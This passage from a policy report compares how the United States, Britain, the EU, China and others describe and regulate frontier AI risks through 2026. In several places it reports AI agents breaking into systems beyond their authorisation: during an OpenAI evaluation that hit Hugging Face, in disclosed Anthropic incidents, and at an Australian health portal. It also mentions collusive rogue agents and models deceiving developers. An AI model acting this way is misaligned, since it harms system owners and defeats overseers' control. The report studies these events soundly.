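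Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, to get information about these models. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations (100 trillion trillion) had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Probably no model had reached the main threshold at the time.

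Critics, many of them Republicans, called this a misuse of a law meant for defence production. The source of the power was unusual, which makes it a good example of an exceptional measure. The duty itself was milder, since companies had to report but the order gave nobody the power to stop a release.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within days of the order, but frontier AI was still a very small priority in money and staff. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, while the cybersecurity agency CISA receives roughly $3 billion a year.

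On 24 October 2024 Biden followed the order with a partly classified national security memorandum. He made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary tests of models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts that a model carries out on its own, and the ability to build other models with the same skills. The NSA and the Energy Department took on classified tests of hacking and nuclear risks. Biden also wanted the security agencies to adopt AI faster to keep rivals from gaining an advantage.

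The White House said at the time that the memorandum made competitors' operations against American AI companies a top-tier intelligence priority. The statement is a rare public hint of where AI ranks in the secret matrix of the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, though this priority concerns spying on American companies rather than danger from the models.

By the end of 2024, the institute had published the results of tests it ran with Britain's AISI on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

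### 2025: a new president and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order, which the Benton Institute reproduces in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it US policy to maintain and increase America's global "dominance" in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

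The change came after a president with different views took office, as with climate change. No new test result or incident explains it. In a December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

AI kept its status as a national security issue, however, while climate change lost that status. Trump cited national security to justify removing AI rules, whereas Biden had cited it to justify adding them. The main danger described in official documents became anything that slowed American companies down.

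In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he also told CAISI to test models for national security risks. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. The examples of risks did not include loss of control, which few people at the time could have called demonstrable outside a laboratory.

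The administration published its action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Most of its more than 90 recommendations are about speed, including fewer rules, quicker permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. In its security chapter, *Winning the Race* warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and weapons development, and assigns CAISI to evaluate them. Elsewhere it recommends research on how models work and how to control them, partly because the military can't rely on a system whose behaviour it can't predict. It treats control mainly as a matter of reliability and doesn't suggest that humanity's survival might depend on it.

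CAISI carried out at least some of this. That autumn it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

### June 2026: a secret benchmark

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave officials a specific model to worry about, and Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is almost entirely about hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump told CISA to help hospitals, banks, utilities and local governments get defensive tools, which could include some of the models that the NSA considers most capable of hacking.

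The arrangement for new models has five steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model crosses it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
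5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A developer may refuse at any point where its cooperation is needed, but the order binds federal agencies. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that civilian agencies must obey, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order provides no new money, and everything in it is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

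The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. It was the first of Trump's executive orders to address such testing, but CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had already announced testing agreements with five developers. The larger change was that an intelligence agency now set the threshold, whereas CAISI had been the companies' main contact.

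The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The government therefore had a compulsory power over models that was not apparent from the June order alone.

### A new vocabulary

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order puts no duties on companies and has no penalties. On 8 October Trump nevertheless wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY".

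The order does not mention any danger. Its stated purpose is to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But it makes later documents harder to interpret, because in federal usage "superintelligence" now has the same legal definition as ordinary AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. Aschenbrenner uses the term to mean AI far more capable than any human. Official mentions of superintelligence will therefore rise sharply after September 2026, even if officials are no more worried than before.

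Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. The order does not say whether he has to publish the proposal.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Also on 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Trump called it "self-policing". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies agreed to four things:

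- Internal controls that monitor models for risks in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor.
- An independent committee of the company's board that reviews compliance.

The promise to prevent unintended access closely matches what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Loss of control, absent from the June order, thus returned to a White House document within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests the attack influenced the text, although Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins and the companies may have proposed the wording.

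The accord itself provides none of the five signs of official status. It issues no directive, provides no public money and grants no special power, and each company hires its own auditor. Arnold & Porter adds that voluntary promises can still shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, were not among the six signatories.

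On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

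Putting the intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. Trump's announcement was broader. He wrote that the group would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and protect the interests of all Americans, and he told it to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force is also expected to examine how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches.

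### The deadlines of 3 December

The Force met the accord's signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. Under it, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting their controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

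Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the Force "set" the deadline for auditors. The White House said that the companies agreed to it, which is a weaker claim. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the whole accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses the date will break a public promise, but the published terms include no penalty. Even so, the dates make the promise easier to check. Whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, but an outsider can ask in January whether a company has an auditor.

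Officials made two statements that week about another danger. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The White House statement repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be right, because upgrading systems across a country takes years and has to start well before attackers are ready. But either statement alone would mislead readers about how worried officials were.

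### Why officials treat delay as a danger

The June 2026 order begins by refusing to hold the industry back through "overly burdensome regulation", then describes new security problems. Officials' statements that autumn showed the same tension. According to Mondaq, Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. STL.News reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

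These positions are consistent if the threat is to America's lead. A month's delay is then itself a loss of security, and a rule that protects the public from a model may weaken the country that built it. Nathan Sears called this the national story and expected it to prevail. Biden also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but his officials thought testing would help the country do so, because people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it.

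The positions are harder to reconcile for misuse and loss of control. An American lead does not make an American model less likely to escape a test or help a criminal, and it may even mean that American networks face a new AI capability first.

Officials' choices when speed and caution conflicted are better evidence of their priorities than their speeches. They ordered agencies to repair their own networks and share information about flaws, which barely delays developers. They kept early access to new models voluntary and shortened the access period before Trump signed. In written policy, they therefore treated delay as the greater danger. The June restrictions on Anthropic are the main exception.

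Fear of China does not fully explain US policy either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that mainly feared China catching up would be unlikely to begin by approving the chips China needs. In November, however, the department restricted Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad.

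Trump may also doubt the danger of an AI takeover. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Such doubt would be consistent with ordering tests for hacking while ignoring takeover, and with the accord he signed two weeks later, because a person can want to stop AI agents from breaking into computers without thinking they could end humanity.

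### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give the government the compulsory powers that Trump's orders lack. Three bills would do so for frontier AI.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, the sponsors describe duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

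In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, the Democrat behind the MONITOR Act, described researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the bill's outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills and consider SAFE the strongest.

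| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New under secretary of commerce for AI security | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Who tests or audits | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency halting orders |
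| Pace of development | Disclosure and audits when AI helps build new AI | No direct limit | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities or the resources behind them grow |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Of the three, only MONITOR keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back a harmless product. Under FRONTIER, the government has to step in to stop a developer, so a slow regulator could miss a dangerous model. SAFE requires models to meet government standards and lets the secretary intervene.

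Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation. SAFE comes closer to covering that case because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. FRONTIER relies partly on reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident", along with theft of model weights and some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

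SAFE is also the only one of the three that would let officials directly control the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to keep capability growth within set limits and maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But CAISI would first have to measure capabilities well enough to enforce a limit. Most of the bill's provisions would also take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency orders would be available almost at once.

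All three bills give the central role to the civilian Commerce Department, while the NSA and the intelligence chief have gained influence in the executive branch. The legislators describe graver dangers than Trump does, but their remedies look more like ordinary regulation.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach,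 which began in a test of an unreleased model.

Other proposals are stricter or narrower. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill "responds directly" to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, which is an unusually plain acknowledgment of outside influence for a sponsor.

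Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

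### What the documents cannot show

The text of an order is a poor guide to why a president signed it. Executive Order 14409 omits the cancelled ceremony and David Sacks's telephone call. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation for the delay, "I didn't like certain aspects of it", which leaves open what he disliked and who had pointed it out. The phrase "national security" reveals even less about motive, since Biden and Trump used it to justify nearly opposite policies.

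Much of the evidence about danger is secret. The public can't read the annex to Biden's memorandum, the NSA's benchmark or the threshold for a "covered" model. Officials may have stronger evidence than anything AISI has published, or the classified files may contain little more than the companies' own test results. A secret assessment should not count as support for either view until someone outside the agencies can examine it.

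A deadline in an order is also not evidence that anyone met it. For Biden's compulsory reports, for example, the Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order. Under Trump, the renaming order is the easiest to verify, because Arnold & Porter found that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already posted a notice about changing its language. It is much harder to learn whether the NSA has designated a covered model or how many experts the government has hired.

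The government can also do more in practice than its published documents say. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, although Trump's June order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. If they are right, developers already wait for official approval that no published order requires. Correspondence between agencies and developers, testimony under oath or an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office would be better evidence of that than another executive order.

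## Official documents compared: Britain, the European Union, China and others

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, Britain, China, Australia and South Korea. Three years later, they describe the danger in very different ways. British ministers talk mainly about weapons, hacking and crime, EU law treats the danger as a product risk, and China's state security minister puts the threat to the political system first.

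All these governments could read much of the same technical evidence, such as AISI's test results and the companies' own reports. Differences in how officials describe the danger therefore probably reflect what each institution may legally do and what each government wants, more than the evidence itself. This inference is imperfect because access to the models was unequal. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes Anthropic's wider release in June as an attempt to make amends with European organisations in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

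### Britain renames its institute

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million to help the country build and adopt safe AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about a race to build superintelligent machines, became its chair in June, and its work soon shifted to testing models for dangerous abilities. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Sunak said the institute's remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent.

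On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth remained chair. The announcement contained no new budget or staff numbers.

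Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He was right about weapons and hacking, which the institute had tested for since its early days, but Sunak's description contradicts him on bias, which had been part of the remit.

Loss of control also remained a concern, although the announcement did not list it among its examples. In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not ignore them. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research programme on keeping AI systems under human control. Its 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra also checked for attacks that the model had not been asked to carry out.

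The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, among the critics of the change. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the defence partnership because frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could create new dangers.

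Kyle justified the name partly by citing a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. But that trend can't explain why the change came that week. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, partly because it said the declaration did not deal enough with national security. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks closely resembled the American warnings against being risk-averse. The new name let ministers keep most of the institute's research while dropping a word that Trump's officials disliked.

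### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 ministers had still not introduced a bill. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September lists no bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (2026).

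Ministers have not given a single clear reason. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. That June it reported a further delay, because they now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which Parliament had argued over at length. They also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

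The institute's dependence on voluntary access may be another reason. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A British law could make developers less willing to cooperate with the institute. It could also give the institute a legal right of access, though no British law could have overridden the American order that cut the institute off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

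Britain treats AI as a security priority in some ways, such as having a dedicated institute with partners in defence and intelligence, but ministers have not sought new powers over developers. The closest they have to a special power predates the institute. Since January 2022 they have been able to block takeovers on national security grounds in 17 sensitive fields, including AI.

### The European Union regulates a product

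The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market, which is also the basis for EU safety rules on toys and machinery. The Act's term for the gravest dangers is "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

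Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four systemic risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these, Trump's order of June 2026 deals only with hacking. The four risks do not include a rival state's lead in AI, which dominates American documents.

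Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. Its powers increase in steps:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

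Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has far more formal power over a model than Trump's June order gives the NSA.

These measures are not exceptional, however. RUSI contrasts the EU's published legal basis with the American threshold, which is classified. A developer in Europe can read the rules in advance, answer the Commission's findings and go to the EU's Court of Justice. Dangerous products have been subject to recall for decades. Strong powers over a company are therefore poor evidence of securitisation unless they depart from how a government normally treats companies.

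EU law also makes it difficult for the Commission to go further. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A commissioner could warn that AI threatens Europe's survival, but the Commission has no army, intelligence service or emergency powers over AI, so the warning would have to persuade national governments. France has already put its AI testing institute, INESIA, partly under the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. The Act's calm language is therefore a poor guide to how worried officials in Paris or Berlin are.

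The published rules also have weaknesses. RUSI points out that the Code of Practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term. A procedure that protects developers from arbitrary decisions could also be too slow in an emergency.

Europeans have come to see American security policy itself as a danger. The June restrictions on Anthropic showed that allies could lose access to a frontier model overnight. RUSI argues that this will strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", and cites the European Commission's plans to support European AI tools and computing. American officials presented the restrictions as protection for the United States, but European users saw them as evidence of their own dependence on decisions made in Washington.

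### China puts political order first

On 14 September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the third version in three years. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI.

The 2025 version of the framework already covered loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes warnings that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also describes recommendations for "circuit breakers" to stop an AI system in extreme situations and for people to keep the final decision. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory writes that the 2025 version aims to guard national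 security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Chinese discussion therefore also treats humanity as a referent object, alongside the state.

According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes the catastrophic risks that American legislators discuss. It also includes risks they do not discuss, such as illegal information that endangers the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls. It recommends giving each AI agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for risky actions.

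OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while the Chinese fear it escaping the control of state and society. Its American examples are bills in Congress, whereas Trump's orders are mostly about hacking and staying ahead. Chinese officials also worry about AI escaping human control.

The two fears carry different legal weight in China. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the binding AI rules so far. Under rules from 2023, for example, public chatbots must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has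 not rushed to add binding law and keeps its influence by updating the framework every year.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, ranked political danger even more clearly in a magazine article that September. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* and etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) give his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-written rumours to threaten China's political system and ideology.
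2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic.
3. Chinese users leak secrets by entering sensitive data into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access to technology.
5. AI develops faster than laws and social institutions can adapt.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

As evidence for the second risk, Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. One of them had helped justify Trump's June order, and Chen uses it to argue for a platform to supervise AI security and for a stronger role for the Communist Party. His fourth risk is largely a complaint about American export controls. He says countries impose such controls in the name of "safeguarding national security".

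Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. His ministry catches spies and protects the political system, while the standards committee writes technical rules. Each emphasises the dangers it already deals with, as Didier Bigo's account of routine security work would predict.

Chinese leaders have also made AI part of emergency planning. In 2024 the Communist Party used the national security chapter of its main reform programme to call for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the party's leaders that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for early warning and emergency response. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, wrote in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Its inclusion is good evidence that officials want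 to be prepared, but gives little indication of which AI emergency they expect.

### One dialogue, two names

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The talks were to take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

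The United States calls its AI dialogue with China the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese government's statement instead calls the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name uses Trump's preferred term for all AI, so it does not show that the Americans expect more powerful systems than the Chinese do.

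The American and Chinese governments again described the same agreement differently, this time on a more important matter. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with Xinhua's version, in which Xi says only that AI should remain under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, uses the same general wording. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed on the narrower point that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a joint text, Bessent's broader claim is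 evidence of how the American side understood the talks.

The warning channel also lacks details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

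Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected.

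So far these events fit Nathan Sears's theory that rivalry limits cooperation on shared dangers. A warning channel requires little from each government and does not slow its companies. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and continued their arms race. Joint limits on testing or training would count against the theory.

### Australia and South Korea

Australia has few frontier developers and no published risk register like Britain's. In September 2025, The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reported on an attempt to make up for the missing register. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance used the British risk assessment method to judge five AI threats over the next five years.

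The experts ranked easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as bioweapons or advanced cyberattacks, as the top priority. They put the chance that this would cause at least "moderate" harm at 40–50%, and expected 201–1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in damage a year if it did. They put the chance for loss of control at 10–20%. Between 78% and 93% of the experts called the government's measures against these threats inadequate.

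"Moderate" harm started at just over nine deaths or $20 million in damage, so 10–20% is not the chance of a catastrophe. The Strategist says that every AI threat it studied exceeds traditional ones such as a terrorist attack on public transport. But assessors for the British register judge malicious risks over two years, not five. If the chance is constant over time, 40–50% over five years is about 18–24% over two, which would lower the British likelihood score from 5 to 4.

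The survey shows that people can apply the British method to loss of control, for which British officials have published no score. The experts' estimates may be unreliable, however, because they had no record of past catastrophes to work from and because people who agree to assess AI threats may be more worried than those who decline.

The authors also claimed that "no one is responsible" for the risks of general-purpose AI in Australia. Medical and aviation regulators could deal with AI in their own fields, but no agency covered models used across many fields. The authors argued for new rules while the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wanted to pause them.

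Their claim soon became less accurate. In November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute, as the experts had recommended. Its national AI plan the next month relied mainly on existing laws, so it gained little new power over developers. In 2026, according to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The experts had listed such unauthorised actions by AI as one of their five threats.

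South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026. OhmyNews describes it as centred on ten areas of use, including energy, health care, hiring and lending, and reports that companies had asked officials only about ten times whether their AI counted as high-impact. The law also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing, but it mainly addresses how decisions made with AI affect people such as patients and job applicants, rather than threats to national survival.

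### The appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported their warning in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The briefing was a securitising move on behalf of humanity, made to the only international body that can declare a threat to peace and impose measures binding on all states.

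Acceptance of the claim that AI threatens international peace and security would be easier to recognise from the UN Security Council, which has 15 members, than from "governments" in general. The threat does not have to be a war, since the council applied the same description to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. A briefing on AI commits no member to anything. A resolution like the one on Ebola would formally accept the claim, but the United States or China could veto it.

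Their interests also differ. At the same meeting, Trump's science adviser opposed new international structures. A week earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and for the UN to play the main role, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. The Chinese position may be sincere, but it also serves China's interests, because most of the leading developers are American and international limits would constrain the United States more. China could also veto any limits proposed in the council.

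### The governments side by side

| Government | Dangers named | Lead body | Legal basis | Exceptional measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Weapons, hacking and crime; loss of control less prominently | AISI | No AI law; voluntary access to models | None known for frontier AI |
| European Union | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | AI Office | AI Act | None; recalls are ordinary product law |
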